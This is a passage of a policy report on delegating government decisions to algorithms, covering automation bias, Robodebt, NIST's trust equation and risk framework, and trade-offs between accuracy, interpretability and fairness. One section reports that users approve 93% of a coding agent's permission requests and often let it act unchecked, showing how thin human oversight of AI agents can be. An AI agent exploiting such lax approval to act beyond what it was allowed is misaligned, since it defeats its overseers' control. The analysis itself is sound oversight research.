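Review therefore saves more than it costs if caseworkers catch more than about 21% of the wrong flags and never cancel a right one. If they catch half of the wrong flags but also cancel 40 of the 400 right ones, at a cost of $1,000 each, the gain falls from $54,500 to $14,500, and canceling 55 would eliminate it.

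Case-by-case review is harder to justify when a system is accurate. If 5% of flags were wrong, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $10 of loss per flag, at a cost of $30. The office would do better to check a sample and offer an easy appeal. But if a false finding of fraud cost an innocent person $5,000, review would be worth its cost at the same 5% error rate as long as the reviewer caught at least 12% of the mistakes.

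The rule leaves out the value to applicants of being heard, which may justify a review that costs more than it saves. That value is a reason to give applicants a real hearing. A caseworker who clicks through a queue of flags doesn't hear them and gives them little protection.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the instruments. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

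Professionals also make such mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
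| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Caseworkers who caught wrong flags as often as the inexperienced radiologists did would fall just short of the 21% that the benefits office needs, while those who matched the most experienced would easily exceed it. The comparison is rough, because the radiologists saw mostly correct suggestions and most of the office's flags are wrong. Caseworkers who know that may be more sceptical, but their scepticism would probably fade if the system improved. People who search for rare things tend to miss them. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

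Experiments on government decisions are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and gave participants a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public followed either kind of advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them alert to discrimination. The study compared two sources of advice, so it does not show that officials catch most errors from either.

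De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real errors in a risk score that staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form a view without the score. Caseworkers who see only a flag and a short summary would have much less information for judging whether the flag was wrong.

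### Ben Green's critique

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect, such as notice an algorithm's mistakes and correct its biases. Second, an ineffective safeguard may be worse than none, because it makes a bad system easier to adopt. An agency can point to the human in charge, and a supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong.

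Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* calls this shift from human to institutional oversight promising. The researcher Johannes Walter similarly warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that people do not always judge an AI's decisions well, partly because they cannot always see how it reached them.

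Defenders of human review reply that these failures come from bad design. Johann Laux argued in a 2023 paper that institutions should plan for overseers who are incompetent or biased, for instance by having several people decide together, limiting their terms and making them give reasons. Earlier experiments found that people followed wrong advice less often when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. The benefits office could have a caseworker assess the file before revealing whether the system had flagged it, although this would take longer.

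The two sides are closer than they seem, since Green does not object to oversight that demonstrably works. But it is hard to demonstrate that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has clear standards for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers recognise their own automation bias.

An office can at least measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures. The benefits office could similarly mix 100 files that it knows to be innocent into the flagged ones. If caseworkers cancelled the flags on 35 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 26% and 45%, above the 21% needed. If they cancelled only ten, the office would know that its reviewers catch too few errors to justify the safeguard. Green is right that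 the office should find this out before relying on its reviewers, because applicants suffer if it wrongly assumes that the reviewers catch enough errors.

### Approving what an AI agent asks to do

People who use AI agents review far more decisions than most officials do, often dozens in an hour. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But users refused only 7% of requests, so they could not have stopped more bad requests than that.

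A caseworker who approved 93% of the benefits system's 1,350 flags would cancel about 95. Even if every cancelled flag were wrong, the caseworker would catch only a tenth of the 950 wrong flags, too few to justify the review. An auditor can calculate this from the approval rate and an estimate of the error rate, without watching anyone work.

Experienced users of the coding agent seem to move away from approving each step. In another analysis, from February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching for signs of trouble instead of answering every request. This approach can work for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but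 it is riskier for a payment or a letter that nobody can take back.

### Robodebt

Australia's government had no legal authority to calculate welfare debts the way its automated Robodebt scheme did. From 2015, it used the scheme to recover welfare payments that it thought people should not have received. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records typically gave a total for a longer period, often a year. Where the government had no fortnightly figures, it spread the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income.

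Michigan's agency had made the same kind of mistake with quarterly wages, but the Australian averages could cover a whole year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in ten fortnights, then received benefits for the other sixteen, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and so to have concealed A$16,000. People with casual or seasonal jobs were especially likely to be wrongly flagged, and are also among the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

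The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Officials had previously gathered the evidence, often by asking the employer. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the person and asked them to confirm or correct the figures online, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If the person did not respond or could not find the payslips, the department could calculate a debt from their average income. The law required the department to establish that a debt existed, so a missing payslip should have counted against the department. Automation let the department increase these checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

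In November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in May 2020 it agreed to repay the money. The same court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

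A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers had told it about sons who killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal ministers considered in 2015 did not make this clear. Outside lawyers reached the same view in 2018, but the department left their advice in draft.

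Redress also failed, because a successful appeal to a tribunal corrected one person's debt but left in place the rule that had caused it. In 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not apply his rulings to anyone else, and it did not challenge them in a higher forum, where they would have become public.

Most of the technical conditions for delegation would not have stopped Robodebt. The software worked as specified, so it could have passed verification, and its calculation was easy to explain because it simply divided annual income by 26. Validation would have caught the fault, because comparing these averages with a few hundred real payslips would have shown that they often misstate fortnightly income. The commission regarded the removal of human judgement as a major cause of the harm, and a caseworker who telephoned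 employers would have prevented many false debts.

A caseworker who followed the same averaging rule by hand would have raised the same unlawful debts. Later versions of the scheme gave staff a larger role but still used averaging. Authority was the first condition to fail, because no law allowed the department to raise a debt on this evidence, whoever did the calculation. The department's own lawyers had identified the problem before it sent the first letter, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on their advice.

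## How the conditions combine and conflict

No law allowed the Robodebt debts, but the system would have scored well on several of the usual conditions, so an assessor who averaged its scores might have passed it. How the conditions combine determines whether strength in some can make up for the absence of another. A 2021 NIST draft report expressed one answer as an equation.

### The trust equation in NIST's 2021 draft

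Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, set out to describe how much a user *u* trusts a system *s* in a context *a*. The equation therefore concerns the trust people feel, which may differ from the trust a system deserves. It has three layers:

T(*u*, *s*, *a*) = UTP(*u*) × PST(*u*, *s*, *a*)

PST = UX × PTT

PTT = Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> × *s*<sub>c</sub>

- UTP, user trust potential, is the user's own disposition to trust AI, which depends on such things as personality, age and experience.
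- PST is perceived system trustworthiness.
- UX, user experience, is mainly how easy and satisfying the system is to use.
- PTT, perceived technical trustworthiness, is a sum over nine characteristics.
- *p*<sub>c</sub>, pertinence, is how much characteristic *c* matters in this context. The user rates each characteristic from 1 to 10, and dividing each rating by the total makes the nine weights add up to 1.
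- *s*<sub>c</sub>, sufficiency, is how good the characteristic is for this context. It equals *m*<sub>c</sub> ÷ *r*<sub>a</sub>, the measured value divided by the risk, which also runs from 1 to 10.

The draft works through two cases. In one, a doctor in a critical care unit uses a diagnostic system, and the risk is 10. In the other, a student uses a system that suggests music, and the risk is 2.

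| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Medical system | Student's rating | Music system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

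Multiplying each rating by the measured value and adding up gives 47.87 for the medical system and 25.34 for the music system. The ratings themselves total 65 and 44, so:

medical PTT = 47.87 ÷ 65 ÷ 10 = 0.074

music PTT = 25.34 ÷ 44 ÷ 2 = 0.288

The draft calculates only accuracy's share of these sums, and its weights for the medical case do not match its ratings. Nine out of 65 is 0.138, but the draft gives 0.12. The error hardly matters, since the printed weights would give a total of 0.073. The draft has no numbers for users' dispositions or user experience, so nobody can finish calculating T.

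Before division by risk, the medical system scores higher than the music system, 0.74 against 0.58. But because its score is divided by 10, even a perfect medical system could score only 0.1, about a third of what the music system gets with no privacy and almost no safety. A doctor could hardly use a scale on which a flawless system fails, though it is reasonable for a doctor to demand more than a student does.

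Stanton and Jensen called the equation illustrative and listed how to rate risk as an open question. When NIST (2021) announced the draft, Stanton asked for experiments to test its ideas. NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 without naming a successor, and keeps the project's page "for historical purposes". Its researchers turned to existing questionnaires about trust in automation and tried them on federal employees and the general public. NIST's *Human-Centered SI* (SI means "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 substituted for AI) reports that the results mostly agreed with theory.

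### What a sum hides

The doctor gives accountability the highest rating because they have to take full responsibility for the diagnosis. The medical system has zero accountability but scores 74% of the maximum for that level of risk. Raising its explainability and safety to 100% would raise the total score as much as raising its accountability from zero to 40%.

Stanton and Jensen describe the nine characteristics as necessary for trust, but their equation adds them together, so a system can lack any one of them and still score above zero. A system that nobody is accountable for loses only about 15% of the maximum score. The outer layers of the equation are products, so a system that is impossible to use gets a trust score of zero.

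The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country rankings, explains that weights in a sum are trade-offs, not measures of importance. The doctor rates accountability 10 to stress that it matters, but in the equation this rating means that losing a point of accountability is exactly offset by gaining a point of safety.

The equation may still describe how users form trust, since a system's good qualities may distract them from a missing one. But it would be a bad rule for deciding whether to delegate. Unlike the equation, NIST's 2023 framework treats trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

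Averaging is still common. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) found it in TrustLLM and in the public leaderboard of DecodingTrust, two benchmarks for language models. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, combines ten scores into a total out of 100 but caps the total at 30 if security, or either of two other critical items, scores below 30. This veto keeps good marks from hiding a critical failure, but it also means that a one-point difference in a critical score can change the total sharply. If the ten weights were equal, an agent with perfect marks elsewhere would get 30 with a security score of 29, and 93 with a security score of 30.

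### A sum, a product and a minimum

Suppose three suppliers offer the benefits office a system, and the office scores each from 0 to 1 on accuracy, resilience and redress.

| System | Accuracy | Resilience | Redress | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.4 |

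A, which offers no way to correct a mistake, has a higher average than B. A ranks last by both product and minimum, but C has the highest product and B has the highest minimum.

Adding quantities makes sense when they are in the same unit and more of one makes up for less of another. The delegation rule is a sum because, once the office has valued wrongful investigations and missed cases in the same unit, fewer of one can offset more of the other.

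Multiplying scores suits a process in which every step must succeed. A wrongly flagged applicant gets redress only if the office's letter arrives, the applicant understands it and appeals, and the reviewer corrects the mistake. Suppose 90% of applicants receive the letter, 80% of those understand it, half of those appeal, and reviewers correct 90% of the mistakes that reach them. The share of mistakes corrected is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.324, or about 308 of the 950. Averaging the four figures would give 0.78, more than twice the actual share. Multiplying also gives a stronger reason than adding to improve the lowest score, as the OECD observes about rankings. If everyone who understood the letter appealed, the number of corrections would double, whereas delivering every letter would increase it by only a ninth.

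Using the lowest score as the overall score suits conditions where the worst one determines the result. Attackers choose the easiest way in, so strong defenses elsewhere don't make up for a weak one. A delegation without legal authority is likewise unjustified, however well everything else works. But the scores must be comparable, and nobody can say whether 0.6 for accuracy is as good as 0.6 for redress. Taking the lowest score across all nine characteristics would also give the draft's music system zero for lacking accountability, even though the student has little reason to mind that. NIST accepts that the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting.

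The office would do better to set a minimum for each condition the decision needs, reject any system that falls below one, and compare the remaining systems by their expected losses. The minimums don't need a common scale. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) defends a similar structure for professionals who rely on generative AI. It requires a system to communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest its output, and treat users as people with relevant knowledge of their own. The paper calls these conditions "non-fungible", meaning that a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, a legal research tool that links every claim to a source may still give a confident but mistaken reading of a case.

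### Accuracy and readable models

An office that has set a minimum standard for each condition may find that improving one worsens another. Some fairness measures are mathematically impossible to satisfy together, as the COMPAS dispute showed. Most other conflicts depend on the data and the system's design, so an office can measure them.

Readable models may lose accuracy because they restrict how facts can combine. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), the kind of model Amsterdam used in Smart Check, adds up a contribution from each input and sometimes from pairs of inputs. It cannot represent a pattern that depends on five facts at once. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared models on four collections of data sets, all in the form of tables. These are the average accuracies:

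| Model | CC-18 (69 data sets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM (readable) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Best tree-based model (opaque) | 84.9% | 86.7% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

The EBM stayed within two percentage points of the best model built from decision trees, and was slightly ahead on one collection. It trailed TabICLv2, a newer model pretrained for tabular data, by 1.4 to 5.1 points, so choosing a readable model now means giving up more performance than it did before opaque models improved. No model was trained on more than 1,600 rows, and the gaps may differ with more data.

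Eisenberg and colleagues' method trails TabICLv2 by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, and it predicts each case with a simple weighted sum that anyone can check. However, an opaque model selects the similar past cases that the weights come from, and the weighted sum does not show why those cases were selected.

A model can also be readable in principle but too long to read. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) tested models on 40 data sets, 16 of them synthetic, measuring how often each ranked a true case above a false one. On average, a compact readable model came within 1.4 percentage points of opaque models built from many decision trees, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) did slightly better than the compact model, but its lookup tables were much larger.

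Averages hide how much the gap between readable and opaque models varies across data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores that combine precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum. On one data set, a plain weighted sum scored 0.701 and the best opaque model 0.716. On another, the weighted sum scored 0.358 and the opaque model 0.974, but a decision tree, which people can also read, scored 0.932. An office should therefore try several readable models on its own past cases before concluding that it needs an opaque one. If the best of them lowered the benefits system's recall from 80% to 78%, the office would miss ten more cases a year, at a cost of $10,000. It could then decide whether a formula that applicants can check is worth that cost.

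### Disclosure and gaming

Publishing how a system decides helps people contest its decisions, but it also shows them which facts to change. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) documented such manipulation in Colombia, where a poverty score determined which households qualified for social programmes. Around the time local officials received the formula, far more households began to score just inside the eligibility threshold than just outside it. Because officials had the formula, keeping it from applicants would not have prevented the manipulation.

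The damage from disclosing how a system decides depends on which facts it uses. If the benefits office discloses that it considers changes of address, a dishonest applicant can leave one off the form. If it discloses that it compares declared income with tax records, the easiest way to avoid a mismatch is to declare the right income, which is what the office wants. Disclosing exact cut-offs is riskier, because an applicant who knows that a gap of $600 is flagged can hide $500.

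The office can publish the facts it uses and its error counts, show the cut-offs only to auditors, and investigate some applications at random, which nobody can prepare for. This reduces the conflict but doesn't end it, because each flagged applicant needs to know what would have changed the result, and comparing a few dozen letters with that information would reveal the cut-off.

### Privacy, bias testing and accuracy

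Testing a system for bias requires knowing who belongs to which group, and offices often have good reasons not to hold that information. Amsterdam could run the journalists' tests of Smart Check itself, using data that it could not share. If an office never collected the data, it cannot run such tests, and an auditor has to guess which group each person belongs to.

Guessing which group people belong to makes disparities look smaller. Suppose the northern and southern applicants in the earlier example were two nationalities, with the same numbers. The version of the system with equal precision flags 16.5% of innocent people in one group and 3.9% in the other, a ratio of more than 4. An auditor who inferred nationality from surnames, and was right about 80% of each group, would find rates of 13.9% and 6.3%, a ratio of only 2.2. The office could get a more accurate figure by asking a sample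 of applicants to tell the auditor their nationality in confidence. Those applicants would give up some privacy, but caseworkers would never see their answers.

Protecting the people in the training data can make a model less accurate. Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so the finished model reveals almost nothing about whether any one person's record was included. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) measured this effect on images of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 98.3% without noise, and 97%, 95% and 90% at three increasingly strict levels of protection.

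NIST warns that the loss of accuracy arises particularly where data are sparse, and that it can affect decisions about fairness. The same noise matters more in a small group. If the benefits office published its count of wrong flags with a random error of about ten either way, the total of 950 would be off by about 1%. A minority with 20 wrong flags might appear to have 10 or 30, which is too imprecise to show whether the system treats that group fairly.

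### When one condition can replace another

Strong verification can replace an explanation when people only need the result to be correct, as with a machine-checked proof or a payment that a second program recomputes. But people who need reasons to object to a decision, such as flagged applicants, still need an explanation.

Redress can replace prior accuracy when people notice mistakes quickly and can undo them. A music system need not be very accurate, as NIST pointed out in 2021, because skipping a song is easy. In general, the highest acceptable error rate is:

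tolerable loss per decision ÷ (loss from a mistake × (1 − share of mistakes corrected × share of the loss recovered))

Suppose an office will tolerate an average loss of $2 per decision, and each mistake costs $200.

| Redress | Mistakes corrected | Loss recovered | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | 1% |
| The four-step appeal above | 32.4% | All | 1.5% |
| A thorough appeal, too late to undo half the harm | 90% | Half | 1.8% |
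| A thorough and prompt appeal | 90% | All | 10% |
| Any appeal against irreversible harm | Any | None | 1% |

A much less accurate system is acceptable only if the people it harms get thorough and prompt redress. Michigan and Australia repaid large sums, but years late, and repayment could not undo all the harm people had suffered in the meantime.

Some conditions cannot be replaced by others. Better software does not give an office a legal power it lacks, and a clear explanation does not supply a person who must answer for the decision. A system also needs some validity, because there is no reason to use one whose flags are no better than chance, however secure and well documented it is. NIST adds that redress often depends on transparency, since people cannot appeal against a decision they do not know about. When harm is irreversible, only evidence gathered beforehand can protect the people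 affected.

### How risk and reversibility set the thresholds

Stanton and Jensen's equation divides every characteristic by the same risk, which lowers the total but cannot change which of two systems for the same task scores higher. Real risks raise the minimum required for some characteristics much more than for others, as three decisions illustrate.

| Condition | Choosing a song | Opening a benefits investigation | Finding someone guilty of fraud |
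|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Better than a random choice | Lower expected loss than caseworkers | Very few false findings, whatever the savings |
| Resilience | May simply stop | Stops when flags surge | Passes the case to a person if anything is missing |
| Verification | None needed | Tests on past cases, then random checks | Independent tests, plus evidence in each case |
| Explanation | None needed | The facts behind the flag | The evidence and the reasons for the finding |
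| Transparency | Little needed | Notice that software chose the file, and published error counts | The same, plus the full record for the accused |
| Freedom from bias | Little needed | Error rates compared across groups | The same, plus proof that does not rest on group averages |
| Who may decide | The machine | The machine, if it meets the other floors | A caseworker |
| Authority and redress | A skip button | A legal power and an easy appeal | An explicit legal power, and no collection before an appeal ends |

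Canada's four impact levels also tie safeguards to reversibility. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department may publish a general explanation of common results for a level I system. For a level IV system, it must explain each refusal to the person concerned, and the Treasury Board must approve the system. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

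The level, however, comes from a sum. The questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has a maximum of 169 risk points, of which only 52 are for the decision's impact, including how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. A system with all 52 and no others would score 31%, which is level II, so no person would have to make the final decision. Real systems also get points for their data and design, but a simple program that uses little data would get few.

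Other Canadian requirements apply at every level, so even a system with a low total must meet them. Departments must consult their lawyers before development starts, test and monitor the results, and tell people how to challenge a decision. Robodebt's department had also consulted its lawyers, so these requirements work only if someone enforces them.

An office can sometimes make a decision more reversible instead of making the system more accurate. Suppose the benefits office stops payments during an investigation, and each wrongful investigation does $300 of harm. The system's mistakes cost more than the caseworkers' once that harm exceeds $263, so the office should not delegate. If it kept paying applicants until an investigation ended, and the harm fell to $100, the system's mistakes would cost less than the caseworkers', even with the same 950 wrong flags. The office would have to recover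 some payments from people who were not entitled to them, and would need to count that cost too.

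## What NIST's trustworthiness characteristics require in practice

To set a minimum for each condition, an office has to know what the condition means and how to measure it. NIST has published lists of such conditions since 2019 and later added advice on measuring them, but it leaves the minimums to each organisation.

### How the list changed

In February 2019 the president ordered NIST to plan how federal agencies should help write technical standards for AI. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), submitted that August, listed seven properties that standards for trustworthy AI should cover: accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. These standards had yet to be written, so no system could comply with the list. The plan divided AI standards into nine areas, and trustworthiness was the only one with no finished standards. NIST thought that explainability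 and security in particular needed more research, and warned that standards written too early can hold back innovation.

The 2021 draft by Stanton and Jensen added accountability and privacy, making nine characteristics, as ANSI's *A Matter of Trust* (2021) reports. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023, regrouped them into seven:

| 2019 plan | 2021 draft | 2023 framework |
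|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | Valid and reliable |
| Reliability | Reliability | Valid and reliable |
| Safety | Safety | Safe |
| Security | Security | Secure and resilient |
| Resiliency | Resiliency | Secure and resilient |
| Explainability | Explainability | Explainable and interpretable |
| Objectivity | Objectivity | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Not among the seven | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
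| Not among the seven | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |

The 2019 plan did mention accountability elsewhere, and it treated privacy as a matter for policy.

NIST now treats accuracy as one part of validity, so a supplier with a high accuracy figure must also show that the figure holds for the intended use. NIST also replaced objectivity with fairness, which shifted attention from distortion in the output to how a system treats people. It regards validity and reliability as the base for all the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as relevant to every one of them.

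The framework also defines its terms better than the draft did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Understanding "Trustworthy" AI* (2021) pointed out that the draft defined its nine characteristics only through formulas. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI* (2022) noted that the table of contents listed a table, possibly of definitions, that was missing from the document. In 2023 NIST took many definitions from international standards. Reliability, for example, means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. By this definition, a benefits system would be unreliable if its recall fell from 80% in January to 48% by June because applicants had learned to avoid being flagged.

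According to the *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST wrote the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations. Its use is voluntary, and an organisation may adopt only the parts that suit it.

### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) turns the characteristics into tasks. It lists 72 outcomes under four functions:

- Govern: the organisation assigns responsibilities, trains its staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how to retire them. Its senior leaders answer for decisions about risk.
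- Map: it describes the intended use, the people affected, the likely benefits and costs, and the system's limits. It then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- Measure: it tests the system for each characteristic, both before deployment and regularly afterwards, and gives people a way to report problems and appeal against results.
- Manage: it reduces, transfers, avoids or accepts each risk, considers alternatives that do not use AI, and makes sure that somebody can switch the system off.

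The functions also cover suppliers. Because the benefits office buys its software, it can measure very little unless its contract gives it access to the system's logs and advance notice of updates.

Under the measure function, each characteristic has its own item:

| Characteristic | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Demonstrate it, and document how far the results apply to other conditions |
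| Safe | Demonstrate it, keep the remaining risk within its own tolerance, and show that the system can fail safely |
| Secure and resilient | Evaluate and document it |
| Accountable and transparent | Examine and document the risks |
| Explainable and interpretable | Explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context |
| Privacy-enhanced | Examine and document the risk |
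| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Evaluate it and document the results |

Only the items on validity, reliability and safety call for the organisation to demonstrate that the system has the property. The benefits office would meet the item on fairness if it found and documented that its system flagged innocent northerners four times as often as innocent southerners. The office would decide whether to address the gap under the manage function, where accepting the risk is one of the options.

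### Applying the framework to the benefits office

These are the main tasks for the four characteristics that matter most to the benefits office, using the 2019 word "objectivity" for the last:

| | Define | Measure | Document | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What makes an application worth investigating | Correct flags, wrong flags and missed cases | How staff chose the test cases, and the margin of error | How many mistakes of each kind to tolerate |
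| Resilience | Which faults and changes to prepare for | How quickly the system stops when staff feed it bad data | Every stoppage and its cause | When the system must stop, and who may restart it |
| Explainability | Who needs an explanation, and for what | Whether the fact named in a letter really caused the flag | The letter, and the version of the model behind it | How many misleading letters to tolerate |
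| Objectivity | Which groups to compare, and by which measure | Error rates and precision in each group | The results for every group, including the bad ones | How large a gap to tolerate |

**Accuracy.** Suppose the city requires a recall of at least 75% and the system's true recall is 80%. The system meets the requirement, but the office has to prove it. The random check of 300 unflagged applications described earlier would show only that recall was above about 62%. To show that it was above 75%, the office would have to investigate roughly 2,000 unflagged applications, more than the 1,350 that the system flags in a year. The office could spread the checks over several years if the supplier left the system unchanged, or the city could settle for a lower minimum. Either way, the city should set the minimum together with the budget for checking it.

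Wrong flags are easier to count than missed cases, because each investigation shows whether the flag was right. An outsider would want the result of every investigation, plus a random sample of unflagged cases drawn by someone with no stake in the outcome. A supplier's summary would not be enough, because it might come from a test in which half the applications warranted investigation.

**Resilience.** The system stops if it raises fifteen flags in a day, which guards against the faulty data feed imagined earlier. That fault would raise the average from 5.4 flags per working day to about 20.6. If flags arrive independently of each other, the choice of limit has these effects:

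| Limit (flags in a day) | False alarms | Chance of catching the fault on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 12 a year | Over 99% |
| 15 | About one in eight years | 92% |
| 20 | Almost never | 58% |

Fifteen looks like a sensible choice here. If the fault went unnoticed on the first day, the system would have raised at most fourteen flags, and caseworkers could still withdraw them. An office whose flags stopped payments immediately might prefer ten and accept a false alarm each month.

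The best evidence for an outsider is a drill. An inspector could feed the system bad data without warning, time how long it takes to stop, and check that the person responsible for restarting it knows what to do.

**Explainability.** Each letter to a flagged applicant names a fact that led to the flag. An inspector could pick 200 letters at random, change that fact in a copy of each file and run the system again. For the applicant with the $700 income gap, the inspector would reduce the gap to $500 and check that the flag disappeared. If the flag disappeared in all 200 cases, the inspector could be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of letters named the wrong fact. The test requires the office to keep old versions of the model, because an updated one might treat the same file differently.

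The test covers explanation accuracy, one of NIST's four principles, but not whether applicants understand the letters. The office could check this by asking some applicants which figure they would dispute and what they would send as proof.

**Objectivity.** Suppose the city decides that innocent people in one area may be flagged at most 1.5 times as often as those in another. The version of the system with equal precision fails because it flags 16.5% of innocent people in the north and 3.9% in the south. The version with equal false positive rates passes. A similar limit on differences in precision would reverse the result. The office therefore has to choose a measure before it sets a limit, and NIST prescribes neither.

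To calculate other measures, an outsider would need each case's result and the applicant's area. The outsider would also need proof that the base rates of 8% and 2% come from random checks.

### Who chooses the numbers

NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, and asks people to resolve conflicts between characteristics openly and give their reasons. The 2019 plan had already left system owners and users to decide which risks to accept, within existing rules.

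Letting organizations set their own risk tolerance works well enough when a company risks its own money, but it works badly at a benefits office, where the people who set the tolerance for wrongful investigations are not the people under investigation. The framework provides for consulting affected communities about assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the office also decides how much to consult its applicants.

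For decisions about the public, an elected body should set the most important thresholds after hearing from the people affected. The city council could decide how many wrongful investigations are tolerable, and the office's managers could then choose technical settings such as the daily limit on flags. The supplier should say what its system can achieve but should not help decide what is acceptable.

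When an organisation sets its tolerance also matters. The researchers in the Swedish breast-screening trial fixed their margin for interval cancers before seeing any results. An office that first counts 950 wrongful flags can then set its tolerance at 1,000 and be sure to pass. NIST asks organisations to document their tolerances but lets them carry out the framework's functions in almost any order, so the framework does not prevent this.

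### The framework in late 2026

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised version among its future work, and the 2023 text remains in use.

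The instruction clearly affects some of the 72 outcomes, such as those on the diversity of the teams that assess risks, but it need not affect the seven characteristics. NIST's page *Trustworthy and responsible SI*, last worded this autumn or later, still lists all seven, including fairness and the mitigation of harmful bias. In any case, an office can compare error rates between the north and south of a city without using any of the disputed words.

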